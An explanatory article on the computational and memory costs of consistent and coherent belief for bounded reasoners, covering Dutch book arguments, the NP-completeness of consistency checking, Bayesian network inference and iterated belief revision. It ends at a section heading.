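# Memory-limited agents and the computational cost of consistent beliefs

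## What would perfectly consistent beliefs require of a reasoner?

A memory-limited agent is a reasoner, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, that can hold only a finite amount of information and take only a finite number of steps before it has to answer or act. Every known reasoner fits that description. The standard formal theories of rational belief, however, describe a reasoner that spots every conflict among its beliefs, draws every conclusion that follows from them and never loses any evidence. Researchers who study memory-limited agents work out how much time and memory this ideal reasoner would need, and what a reasoner with less should aim for.

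Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have all contributed to this subject. The economist Herbert Simon made an early contribution in 1955, when he proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a decision maker who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. Simon called this programme bounded rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

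### Consistency, closure and coherence

A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. Someone who believes that the library opens every weekday, that today is Tuesday and that the library is shut today has inconsistent beliefs, although any two of them could be true together.

A set of beliefs is closed under logical consequence if it contains everything that follows from its members. Someone who believes that the library opens every weekday and that today is Tuesday, but has not inferred that it opens today, has beliefs that are consistent but not closed.

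Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the derivation. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win.

Coherence is the counterpart of consistency for beliefs that come in degrees. Degrees of belief, or credences, are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, someone with credence 0.7 in rain must have credence 0.3 in no rain, so 0.4 would be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents the laws as three requirements on a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true: no possibility gets a negative credence, the credences in the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. Together, these require logical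 omniscience. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it must get credence 1. If A entails B, then B holds wherever A does, so B must get at least as much credence as A, whether or not anyone has noticed the entailment.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey these laws uses betting. Suppose a person's credence in a claim is also the price she will pay for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. If her credence is 0.60 in A and 0.50 in not-A, she will pay 0.60 for a bet on A and 0.50 for a bet on not-A. Exactly one of the bets will win, so she pays 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whether or not A is true.

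A set of bets like this, each acceptable by itself but together certain to lose, is called a Dutch book. Credences that add up to too little also expose her to a sure loss. At 0.40 and 0.50, she would sell both bets for a total of 0.90 and then owe 1. By a general theorem, whenever betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. Under suitable restrictions on the bets, prices that obey the laws allow no such set.

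The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because the person can decline to bet or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. Alan Hájek also notes that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of the same bets and give her a sure gain. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay gave rise to the argument, seems to have had a different concern, since he complained that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented. The two bets together are worth exactly 1, but she values them at 1.10 when they are offered separately. On this reading, the loss is only a symptom of her inconsistent valuations. That is a better argument, though it still assumes that credences should set betting prices.

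Another argument is based on accuracy instead of betting. Each credence's error is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. With credences of 0.60 in A and 0.50 in not-A, the total error is 0.41 if A is true and 0.61 if A is false. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, the error falls to 0.405 and 0.605. The coherent pair is more accurate whether A is true or false, so the incoherent person gives up accuracy needlessly.

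### One moment and many

The requirements so far apply to beliefs held at the same time. A reasoner's beliefs may be perfectly consistent on both Monday and Tuesday but still have changed unreasonably in between. Further rules are needed to judge how beliefs change over time.

The usual rule for updating credences is conditionalisation. When a reasoner learns some evidence, she sets her credence in every possibility it excludes to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. For example, before Arthur Eddington's expeditions set out in 1919 to observe the bending of starlight predicted by general relativity, an astronomer might have given 0.2 to "the theory is true and light bends", 0.2 to "the theory is false and light bends anyway" and 0.6 to "light does not bend". Once the bending is observed, the 0.6 goes to zero and the other two are multiplied by 2.5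 to give 0.5 each, so her credence in the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

A Dutch book can also be made against people who break this rule, and Talbott (2001) gives an example. The agent thinks a statement S is 50 per cent likely on the supposition that some evidence E turns up, but will in fact become 60 per cent confident in S if it does. A bookmaker buys a 1-dollar bet on S from the agent for $0.50, to take effect only if E turns up, and in that event sells the same bet back for $0.60, so the agent loses $0.10. The agent also buys a side bet that costs $0.02 and returns $0.10 if E turns up. With all three bets, the agent loses $0.02 whether or not E turns up. The fault can't be found at any single moment, because the agent buys back the first bet after making the other two and accepts only fair prices at each stage.

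Conditionalisation also implicitly requires an agent to remember what its evidence has ruled out. Once a possibility has probability zero, no later update can raise it, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. An agent that forgets the evidence and becomes uncertain about that possibility again has violated the rule.

Plans can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a hiker decides in the morning to keep half her water for the descent. By noon she has learned nothing new, but she now judges it best to drink it all. This conflict between the plan she judged best beforehand and what she judges best when the time comes is called dynamic inconsistency.

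Philosophers dispute whether there are any real requirements across time. People may change their minds, and a preference on Tuesday that conflicts with one on Monday is not evidence of inconsistency on either day. Some philosophers therefore hold that rationality governs only single moments, and look for rules about present beliefs that would imitate conditionalisation over time. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising of these substitutes fail and proposes a new one. The dispute matters a great deal for an agent with poor memory, because forgetting cannot in itself violate a rule that covers only the present moment.

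### How the ideal entered the theory

Nobody set out to claim that people are logically omniscient. The assumption came in with two very convenient pieces of mathematics.

One of them is the model of knowledge in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of modern epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Hintikka worked with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, and the yard may also contain a dog that never barks. There are four possible worlds, because the hen and the dog may each be present or absent. The clucking rules out the two without a hen. Zoe knows whatever is true in both remaining worlds, so she knows that there is a hen. Belief works the same way, and an agent's beliefs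 are consistent as long as at least one world remains.

Zoe's knowledge in this model is therefore closed under logical consequence. What she knows is true in every world she hasn't ruled out, so anything that follows from it is also true in all those worlds, and she counts as knowing it however long the proof is.

Hintikka saw the problem in the same book. He wrote that a person who knows one thing "may fail to see" that it entails another, particularly when the statements are complicated. He first responded by changing the vocabulary. He would not call someone inconsistent for knowing the axioms of a theory but missing a distant consequence, because the word suggests dishonesty or irrationality. Instead, he called denying the consequence "indefensible". Critics objected that this applies a negative label to a proposition when the shortcoming is the thinker's. Few were satisfied with the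 change, and logicians have been building models without logical omniscience ever since.

The other piece of mathematics is expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet three conditions, the agent chooses as though it were weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the highest total. Roughly, the agent must rank all gambles without cycles, must treat no outcome as infinitely better than another, and must keep two gambles in the same order when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Bayesian decision theory uses the agent's own credences as the probabilities, so the agent must also meet every requirement of coherence.

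Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, was uneasy about this requirement. In 1967 he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Because mathematics determines the digit, the theory would require the person to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected, without being able to prove it, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

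### Storage, working memory and computing time

Savage worried about computing time, but a reasoner can also run short of storage or working memory. Having plenty of one of these three resources does not make up for a lack of another.

Storage is the total amount a memory can hold, measured in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. A memory of b bits can be in any of 2<sup>b</sup> distinct memory states, so ten bits give 1,024 states and twenty give a little over a million. The simplest model of an agent with fixed storage is the finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of memory states whose next state depends only on its present state and the latest observation. For example, a machine that counts heads in a run of coin tosses might have four states, one each for zero, one, two, and three or more heads. After the third head, it cannot distinguish three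 heads from three hundred, and no later computation can recover the difference.

Working memory is the small part of memory whose contents a reasoner can compare at one moment. In 1956 George Miller put the capacity of human short-term memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's later estimate, also reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, is nearer four. Grouping helps, since "yellow dog" can be held as one item instead of two, but the number of groups is limited too. Everything else is in long-term memory and has to be recalled before it can be used, and recall is selective. Neil Macrae and Malcolm MacLeod gave people twenty facts about an imaginary island and had half of them practise ten. That half later remembered the other ten facts worse than people who had practised none. So a person can store all three beliefs about the library for years and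 never notice the conflict, because they never come to mind together. Christopher Cherniak used this limit to argue for dividing memory into compartments.

Computing time is the number of steps a task takes, and the important measure is how fast that number grows with the size of the problem. Three computer science terms recur in the literature. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The worst case is the most steps a method needs on any input of a given size,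 so a problem may be hard in the worst case but easy on most of the inputs that arise in practice.

The two kinds of growth differ enormously. For a problem of size 60, a method whose number of steps is the square of the size needs 3,600 steps. A method that tries every combination of 60 yes-or-no answers needs about 10<sup>18</sup> steps, which would take more than 36 years at a billion steps a second.

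### Do limits change the standard or excuse the failure?

No one in this debate thinks that people meet the ideal. Philosophers disagree about what follows from that.

Defenders of the ideal often compare it to physics, where students learn about motion without friction before motion with it. On this view, the perfect reasoner sets the standard and people approximate it to different degrees. A reflective adult, for example, checks more of her beliefs against one another than a small child does. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists later add friction and get a more accurate theory, whereas many philosophers who describe ideal reasoners treat the description as the finished standard. Robin McKenna, in a post for Oxford University Press (2023) about the book *Non-Ideal Epistemology*, asks why an ideal thinker should be the model at all, since people are bound to fall short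 of it.

The main objection to the ideal is that "ought" implies "can". If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, Beth has no duty to lift it off him, because she can't. By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to find every contradiction among her beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee replied in 1985 that belief is different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a mother who cannot bring herself to weigh the evidence that her son committed a crime. Her evidence still supports his guilt, and most people would say that she ought to believe he is guilty. But her obstacle is distress, and the inference itself is easy. If the evidence established his guilt only through a proof of ten thousand steps, far fewer people would say that she ought to have seen it.

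Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, offers a way to keep both standards. She borrows an account of language on which "ought" picks out the best of the open options, and speakers vary in what they treat as open. Suppose it is twenty to six and Kerry is an hour away from the library. We can say that she ought to return her books by six o'clock, and also that, given the circumstances, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two statements do not conflict, because the second takes her lateness as settled. Carr argues that the ideal and the everyday "ought" similarly rank beliefs on one scale, but the everyday one takes some human limits as settled. On her view, the ideal norms apply to people even though people fail to meet them.

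Carr goes further and gives the ideal a privileged place, arguing that only the ideal standard doesn't depend on convention and context to settle which limits to hold fixed (a normal lifespan? this person's memory? her memory when tired?). Anyone who proposes a standard for limited reasoners does have to say which limits it holds fixed, but it is less clear that this makes the standard inferior. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) is a direct reply to Carr. It argues that results about ideal reasoners count as robust only after someone has confirmed that they hold in other settings too, and that capturing the fundamental nature of epistemic norms requires the tools of non-ideal epistemology.

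The two sides are closer than they sound about how to advise a reasoner. A standard for judging answers is different from the best instructions for reaching them. The axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct, for example, but no one teaches children to add by reciting them. Carr herself grants that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. Savage's example of a digit of π shows why. Suppose someone has not computed the digit and gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. She is incoherent by the strict standard, which requires a credence of 1 in the true digit and 0 in the others. If she picked a digit at random and became certain of it, she would have a one in ten chance of perfect coherence and a nine in ten chance of being certain of a mathematical falsehood.

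## How hard is it to check whether beliefs are consistent?

Comparing beliefs two at a time is the obvious way to check them, but it can miss inconsistencies among three or more beliefs, such as the three about the library's opening days. A set of 140 beliefs has 9,730 pairs, so a person who spent five seconds on each would finish in under fourteen hours.

*How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, 2004) gives a similar example from the Chernobyl disaster. Engineers would not believe that the reactor was in ruins, even though firemen showed them chunks of graphite from inside it. Simplified, the three beliefs are that the reactor is intact, that if it is intact there is no graphite outside it, and that there is graphite outside it. Logicians write this pattern as p, "if p then q" and not-q.

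Comparing beliefs three at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone believes A, that A implies B, that B implies C, and so on up to Z, but also believes not-Z. These 27 beliefs are inconsistent, but any 26 of them could all be true together, so she would find nothing wrong even if she checked every group of 26.

### The truth-table method

A truth table tests all the beliefs at once. It has a row for every combination of true and false values for the atomic claims, which are the simplest claims that occur in the beliefs. The reactor example has two atomic claims, so its table has four rows.

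| Reactor intact? | Graphite outside? | "It is intact" | "If intact, no graphite outside" | "There is graphite outside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | true |
| yes | no | true | true | false |
| no | yes | false | true | true |
| no | no | false | true | false |

Each pair of beliefs has a row where both are true, but no row makes all three true, so the set is inconsistent.

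Checking consistency with a truth table always gives the right answer, but each extra atomic claim doubles the number of rows. With 100 atomic claims there are 2<sup>100</sup> rows. Johnson-Laird and colleagues point out that a computer checking a million rows a second would need more than 40 quadrillion years to check them all.

Cherniak made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that runs for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. By his reckoning, 138 logically independent propositions would be too many for it to check. The arithmetic holds up. A proton is about 1.7 × 10<sup>-15</sup> metres across, so light crosses it in roughly 5.6 × 10<sup>-24</sup> seconds, and in 20 billion years the machine could check about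 1.1 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows. A table for 138 propositions has 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows and would take about 62 billion years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the calculation with 140 beliefs, but wrongly describes the result, 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, as the number of pairs to check rather than the number of truth-table rows. The mistake matters because a person could check all the pairs.

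However, Cherniak's calculation is less damaging than it looks. The number of rows in a truth table depends on the number of atomic claims, so 140 beliefs built from ten atomic claims need only 1,024 rows. If the 138 propositions were themselves the beliefs and were logically independent, there would be nothing to check, because independent propositions can always be true together.

He also worked out how long only one method takes, which is checking a truth table. The chain from A to Z has 26 atomic claims, so its truth table has about 67 million rows, but starting at A and following the implications leads to Z, and the contradiction, in 25 steps. Showing that checking consistency is hard in general would require showing that every method is slow on some sets of beliefs.

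### Cook's theorem

Checking a set of beliefs for consistency is an instance of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula is true in at least one row of its truth table. The beliefs are consistent exactly when the formula that joins them all with "and" is satisfiable. Nobody has proved that this problem has no fast algorithm, but Cook (1971) proved a theorem that is nearly as discouraging, because it implies that satisfiability is NP-complete.

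The proof turns other problems into questions about consistency. For any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, Cook showed how to quickly write a formula that describes a run of that computer. The formula's atomic claims describe the contents of each part of the machine's memory at each moment. The rest of the formula requires the machine to start with the given problem, follow its program and end by accepting the solution. Any row of the truth table that makes the formula true describes a successful run, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when a solution exists.

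A quick way to check any set of beliefs would therefore also let us quickly draw up school timetables, pack lorries and break much of the encryption on the internet. People have tried hard to find quick methods for all of these tasks, and their failure is good evidence, though not proof, that there is no such way to check beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, it is still a conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

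Consistency is also easier to demonstrate than inconsistency. A single truth-table row in which all the beliefs are true proves that they are consistent. Proving them inconsistent with a truth table requires ruling out every row, and no known proof method always gives a short proof of inconsistency.

People seem to check consistency by searching for one row of the truth table that makes every statement true. Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that we imagine one possibility, test each statement against it and look for another only if it fails. In one of their experiments, people read three statements about a chair and judged whether all could be true. They were right 97 per cent of the time when the first possibility they were likely to imagine fitted all three statements, but only 39 per cent of the time when it failed and they had to find another. The harder task had the same number of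 atomic claims, so its truth table had the same number of rows.

Consistency is harder to check when beliefs can use "all" and "some" as well as words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". A reasoner that systematically searches through proofs will eventually find any contradiction in such beliefs, but if they are consistent the search may never end, and no other method is guaranteed to settle every case. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) similarly proves that no program can compute the credences that a logically omniscient agent would have in statements of this richer language. *Logical Induction* (2016) notes that reasoners who are uncertain about logic itself can check whether finitely many sentences are consistent in the truth-table sense, but can do little more.

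### Degrees of belief

Replacing firm beliefs with credences doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.3 in "A and B". Any two of these credences are coherent together, but all three imply that "A or B" has probability 1.1, which is more than the maximum of 1.

A list of credences is coherent if each row of the truth table can be given a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weights of the rows where a claim is true add up to the credence in that claim. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete. This is at least as hard as checking whether ordinary beliefs are consistent, which is the special case where every credence is 1, but it is not much harder. If 50 credences are coherent, weights on at most 51 rows can reproduce them, so a short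 list of rows and weights is enough to prove coherence.

A reasoner can avoid checking its credences for consistency by building them as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, such as from "rain" to "wet pavement", and a small table of probabilities for each variable. Multiplying one matching entry from each table gives the probability of each combination of the variables' values. As long as each table obeys the laws of probability, the resulting probabilities do too.

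The difficulty returns when the reasoner wants a probability that isn't in the tables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as satisfiability. A consistency check can be turned into this kind of calculation by making each atomic claim true with probability one half, then adding variables that represent whether each belief, and finally the whole set, is true. The beliefs are consistent exactly when the last variable has a probability above zero of being true.

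Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding an approximate answer can also be NP-hard, even when the reasoner will accept a fairly large error. Simulation, for example, is slow when the evidence is improbable. To estimate how likely a claim is given some evidence, a program can generate thousands of imaginary cases from the network and keep those that match the evidence. If the evidence has one chance in a billion, the program generates about a billion cases for each one it keeps.

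### Time is the problem, not memory

All these methods can take an enormous amount of time, but they need not use much memory. A computer checking 2<sup>138</sup> rows never has to store the whole table. It can write down one row as a string of 138 zeros and ones, test the beliefs against it, and then add one to the string to get the next row. Apart from the memory that stores the beliefs, it needs only a little working space and 138 bits for the current row, which fit in 18 bytes. So a lack of memory doesn't make Cherniak's task impossible.

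Dantas (2016), in *Almost Ideal*, found the same pattern in a simulation. He compared two programs that explored a cave containing pits, gold and a monster, guided by clues such as breezes and smells. One was a Bayesian reasoner that updated its credences. The other drew provisional conclusions and withdrew them when new information counted against them. In 1,000 trials at each cave size, the memory each program needed grew only as a power of the cave's size. The second program's running time grew in the same way, but the Bayesian program's grew exponentially. Both scored about two-thirds of the maximum, so the Bayesian program's extra computation did not improve its score, at least in this game.

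### When a small memory makes a proof longer

Checking the rows of a truth table needs little memory because no row depends on the one before. A proof can need more, because its later steps use earlier results. If a reasoner has no room to keep a result, it has to derive it again.

Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues have studied reasoners with a fixed number of memory cells, each holding one formula. They have used automated planning software to find how the length of a deduction varies with the number of cells. An invented example shows why it varies. Suppose long-term memory contains the facts a, b, c and d and four rules. The rules let the reasoner infer L from a and b; M from L; N from M, c and d together; and its goal, G, from L and N. At each step, the reasoner either copies one fact into a cell or applies one rule to the contents of its cells, overwriting a cell if necessary.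 The rules take up no cells.

| Step | Contents with four cells | Contents with three cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a, b | a, b |
| 3 | L, b | L, b |
| 4 | L, M | L, M |
| 5 | L, M, c | L, M, c |
| 6 | L, M, c, d | d, M, c |
| 7 | L, N, c, d | d, N, c |
| 8 | G, N, c, d | a, N, c |
| 9 | | a, N, b |
| 10 | | L, N, b |
| 11 | | G, N, b |

With four cells, the reasoner keeps L throughout and finishes in eight steps. With three, it needs every cell for M, c and d at step 6, so it has to discard L and derive it again from a and b, which takes three more steps. With two, it cannot reach G, because the rule for N needs three formulas in memory at once.

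Three extra steps are not many, but the extra work can multiply. In a proof with twenty levels, a reasoner might use each lemma twice to derive the next one and have no room to keep it between uses. It would then have to derive the lowest lemma 2<sup>20</sup> times, which is more than a million. One extra memory cell for each lemma would remove the repetition.

Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, argues that we shouldn't ascribe a belief to an agent if its cognitive limits would stop it from assenting to that belief. Roughly, he counts an agent as believing what it can work out within a given amount of time or memory. He quotes Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, who remark that a program might be able to establish "A and B" in a certain time but not "B and A". On Jago's account, an agent could therefore believe one and not the other, although they mean the same. That sounds wrong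 as a description of a person, but it may be accurate for a program that works through its rules in a fixed order.

### Are the hard cases rare?

The theorems concern the worst case, which a reasoner might rarely face. The best evidence for this view comes from SAT solvers, programs that engineers use to look for faults in chip designs. These programs often settle questions with hundreds of thousands of atomic claims, far more than Cherniak's 138. A solver guesses that one claim is true or false, works out what follows, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record which guesses together caused the contradiction so that they don't try that combination again. These records fill up memory, so the solvers delete many of them and may later repeat some of the work.

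Still, solvers do well partly because of the problems engineers give them. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the rule of inference behind most of these programs, handles one very simple family of problems badly. In each problem, every pigeon must have its own hole, but there is one more pigeon than there are holes. Counting is enough to show that this is impossible, but the shortest proof by resolution grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

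Some kinds of belief, such as Horn clauses, are always easy to check. Horn clauses are plain facts, rules such as "if the lamp is plugged in and switched on, it is lit", and bans on particular combinations of facts. A rule can have many conditions but only one conclusion, and neither the conditions nor the conclusion may contain "not". An algorithm can check a set of Horn clauses by starting with the facts and repeatedly adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions all hold. The set is inconsistent exactly when this produces a banned combination. No rule has to be used twice, so the time grows only in proportion to the total length of the beliefs. The reactor beliefs and the chain from A to Z both have this form. "The butler or the gardener did it" is not a Horn clause, because it leaves two possibilities to explore.

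Bayesian networks are also easy when they are shaped like a tree, with only one path between any two variables. A program can then summarise each branch in a small table without considering all the variables together. It also helps if the variables split into independent groups. In one situation in Dantas's cave, every square at the edge of the explored area depended on every other, and the Bayesian program needed a table of 512 lines. In another, the cave divided into two independent parts, and the program needed only two tables of 32 lines.

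It is unclear how far human beliefs divide up in this way. Johnson-Laird and colleagues suggest that people keep their beliefs in separate sets, since what someone believes about Walt Whitman has nothing to do with what she believes about golf. But unrelated beliefs can unexpectedly become connected. For example, a detective's beliefs about a railway timetable may have no bearing on her beliefs about a suspect until he claims to have been on the 6.15 train.

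Some psychologists who describe the mind as a Bayesian reasoner answer instead that the brain only approximates the ideal calculation. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximation by itself does not remove the problem. Approximation is also intractable for unrestricted networks, as Dagum and Luby's theorem illustrates. Kwisthout and his colleagues argued that psychologists who claim people reason this way must say which features of everyday situations make the calculation feasible. This seems right, and naming those features makes the claim testable, because people should do badly when the features are missing.

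Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), conclude that coherence cannot be a universal benchmark of rationality, partly because computational limits often put it out of reach. The theorems alone don't quite establish this. They set no limit for belief sets of any particular size, and a reasoner can have coherent credences without being able to check every possible list of beliefs, for example by building its credences as a network. But if the usual conjecture is correct, no reasoner can have a quick method that works for whatever beliefs it acquires. This is still a serious limitation for people, who pick up beliefs from conversation, reading and experience without choosing their logical form.

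A program can also use a test that is quick but sometimes wrong. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) uses a deliberately naive one, so that a chosen level of effort limits how much computation the reasoning takes. After some simplification, the test treats a set of beliefs as suspect if a claim and its negation both appear in it. This catches real contradictions but also raises false alarms. For example, the beliefs "A or B" and "not-A or C" would fail the test, although both are true whenever B and C are.

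## How much memory does it take to store and revise consistent beliefs?

A reasoner that discovers a contradiction among its beliefs has to give up at least one of them, and the beliefs alone may not determine which. To choose sensibly, it must also store how strongly it holds its beliefs, or why it holds them. This extra information can take far more memory than the beliefs themselves.

A set of beliefs closed under logical consequence is infinite, because A entails "A or B", "A or B or C", and so on. No computer can hold such a set, as *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012) points out. A practical system therefore has to store a finite list of beliefs and derive others from it when it needs them.

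### The AGM theory

Most research on belief revision starts from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM theory its name. They distinguished three kinds of change. Expansion adds a new belief and its consequences, even if the result is inconsistent. Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation. Revision adds a new belief and removes enough old ones to keep the set consistent.

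This theory has eight postulates for revision. The reasoner must end up believing the new information. Its beliefs must be closed under logical consequence, and they must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. If the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it and gives up nothing. Logically equivalent reports must have the same effect, even if their wording differs. Learning "A and B" must lead to the same beliefs as learning A and then adding B, provided that B doesn't conflict with what the reasoner believes after learning A.

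These rules often leave a choice. In an example from Liberatore's *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2025), someone believes that a train and a bus both run between Rome and Viterbo, and then learns that at least one of them does not. She could give up either belief, and early theories treated the two options as equally good. But the bus is a replacement service that runs only when the train doesn't, and anyone who knew that would keep the belief about the train and give up the one about the bus.

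A plausibility ordering supplies the missing information. It ranks the possible situations, and the reasoner believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. Liberatore's traveller finds it most plausible that only the train runs, next most plausible that only the bus runs, and less plausible than either that neither runs. To complete the example, suppose that she ranks "both run" third and "neither runs" last.

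At the start, she believes that the train is running and the bus is not. If she learns that the train is not running, two situations remain possible, and "only the bus runs" ranks higher than "neither runs", so she concludes that the bus is running. She could not have worked this out from a list of her two original beliefs, because crossing out "the train is running" would still leave her believing that the bus is not running.

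Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that, when there are finitely many atomic claims, every revision method that obeys the AGM postulates can be described as one that ranks possible situations by plausibility. The new beliefs are the ones that hold in the most plausible situations where the new information is true.

However, the AGM theory covers only one revision. It determines what the traveller should believe once she hears about the train, but not how she should then rank the four situations, and she will need a ranking when more news arrives. Theories of iterated revision solve this by revising the whole ranking each time. Her beliefs are then whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations.

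### Natural and lexicographic revision

The two rules researchers have studied most differ in how much of the ordering they change. Natural revision takes the most plausible situations in which the new information is true and moves them to the top, leaving the rest in their old order. Lexicographic revision moves every situation in which the new information is true above every situation in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. It is named after dictionary order because the newest information counts first and older information only breaks ties, just as the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

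| Rank | Before the news | After "no train", natural revision | After "no train", lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only the train | only the bus | only the bus |
| 2 | only the bus | only the train | neither |
| 3 | both | both | only the train |
| 4 | neither | neither | both |

Under either rule, the traveller now believes the bus is running. Suppose she then learns that the bus isn't running either. With natural revision, the most plausible situation without a bus is "only the train", so she goes back to believing that the train is running, although nobody has withdrawn the report that it isn't. With lexicographic revision, she concludes that neither is running.

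Natural revision sometimes gives a better answer than lexicographic revision. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (Liberatore, 2021) describes a hunter who hears from a peasant that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and from a postman that there is something red in it. The hunter throws stones into the thicket, nothing flies out, and he concludes that there is no bird. He now suspects that both men were joking, so he should also stop believing that there is something red in the thicket. Natural revision gives this result, but lexicographic revision would preserve his belief in something red. If he had seen a red animal himself and only mistaken it for a bird, lexicographic revision would be right. Liberatore concludes that a reasoner should choose a rule for each revision according to how it got the information.

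Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for iterated revision in 1997, but both rules satisfy them. The postulates require a revision to preserve the order among situations where the new information is true, and the order among those where it is false. The revision also must not lower a situation where the information is true relative to one where it is false.

### Four ways to store the ordering

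With n atomic claims, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible situations, so thirty claims give 1,073,741,824 situations to rank. Liberatore compares four ways of storing the ranking.

The most direct way to store beliefs is an explicit list of comparisons, with an entry for each pair of situations in which the first is at least as plausible as the second. The traveller's four situations need ten entries, including one for each situation compared with itself. The list grows exponentially with the number of atomic claims, even for a reasoner with very few opinions.

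A reasoner can instead store the ordering as a sequence of formulas, where the first describes the most plausible situations, the second describes the next most plausible, and so on. This saves a lot of space when a short formula covers many situations. For example, someone who expects snow and has no other opinions needs only two formulas, "snow" and "no snow", however many other atomic claims there are.

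The remaining options store a history of revisions instead of the resulting ordering of situations by plausibility. All situations are equally plausible at first. The reasoner records each piece of information it receives, and either natural or lexicographic revision determines the ordering.

The traveller's original ordering has a lexicographic history of only two formulas. Let b be "the train runs" and a be "exactly one of the two runs", and suppose that she learned b and then a. Liberatore writes this history as [a, b], with the newest formula on the left. Learning b puts the two situations with a train above the two without. Learning a then splits both of these levels and leaves four:

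| Level | Formula | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | only the train |
| 2 | a and not-b | only the bus |
| 3 | not-a and b | both |
| 4 | not-a and not-b | neither |

A lexicographic revision can split every existing level in two, so the number of levels can double each time. If the history consists of n separate atomic claims, every situation ends up on its own level, and n formulas represent 2<sup>n</sup> levels. A natural revision splits at most one level, so m natural revisions produce at most m + 1 levels. Matching the lexicographic history therefore takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 natural revisions.

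| Representation | Entries needed for the ordering that 30 separate claims produce | Converts without exponential growth into |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | about 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | levels, natural history, lexicographic history |
| Levels | 1,073,741,824 | natural history, lexicographic history |
| Natural history | at least 1,073,741,823 | levels, lexicographic history |
| Lexicographic history | 30 | none of the others |

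Converting levels into a history is easy. The reasoner treats the formula for the lowest level as the first it learned and the formula for the top level as the last, so that each level lands above the ones before it. This works with either rule. Converting a natural history into levels also takes little memory, because each revision adds only one level and a little text. Converting a lexicographic history into levels can take a lot of memory, and the proof only requires counting levels. Unlike most of the results about computing time, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

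Even a lexicographic history can't store every ordering compactly. With n claims, a reasoner can rank the 2<sup>n</sup> possible situations without ties in (2<sup>n</sup>)! ways, and each ranking needs its own description. For thirty claims, most of these rankings take about 31 billion bits, or nearly four gigabytes, whatever method the reasoner uses. A short history works only for orderings with a pattern. Liberatore suggests that people may also remember how plausible things are through a few general rules with exceptions.

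### The price of a short history

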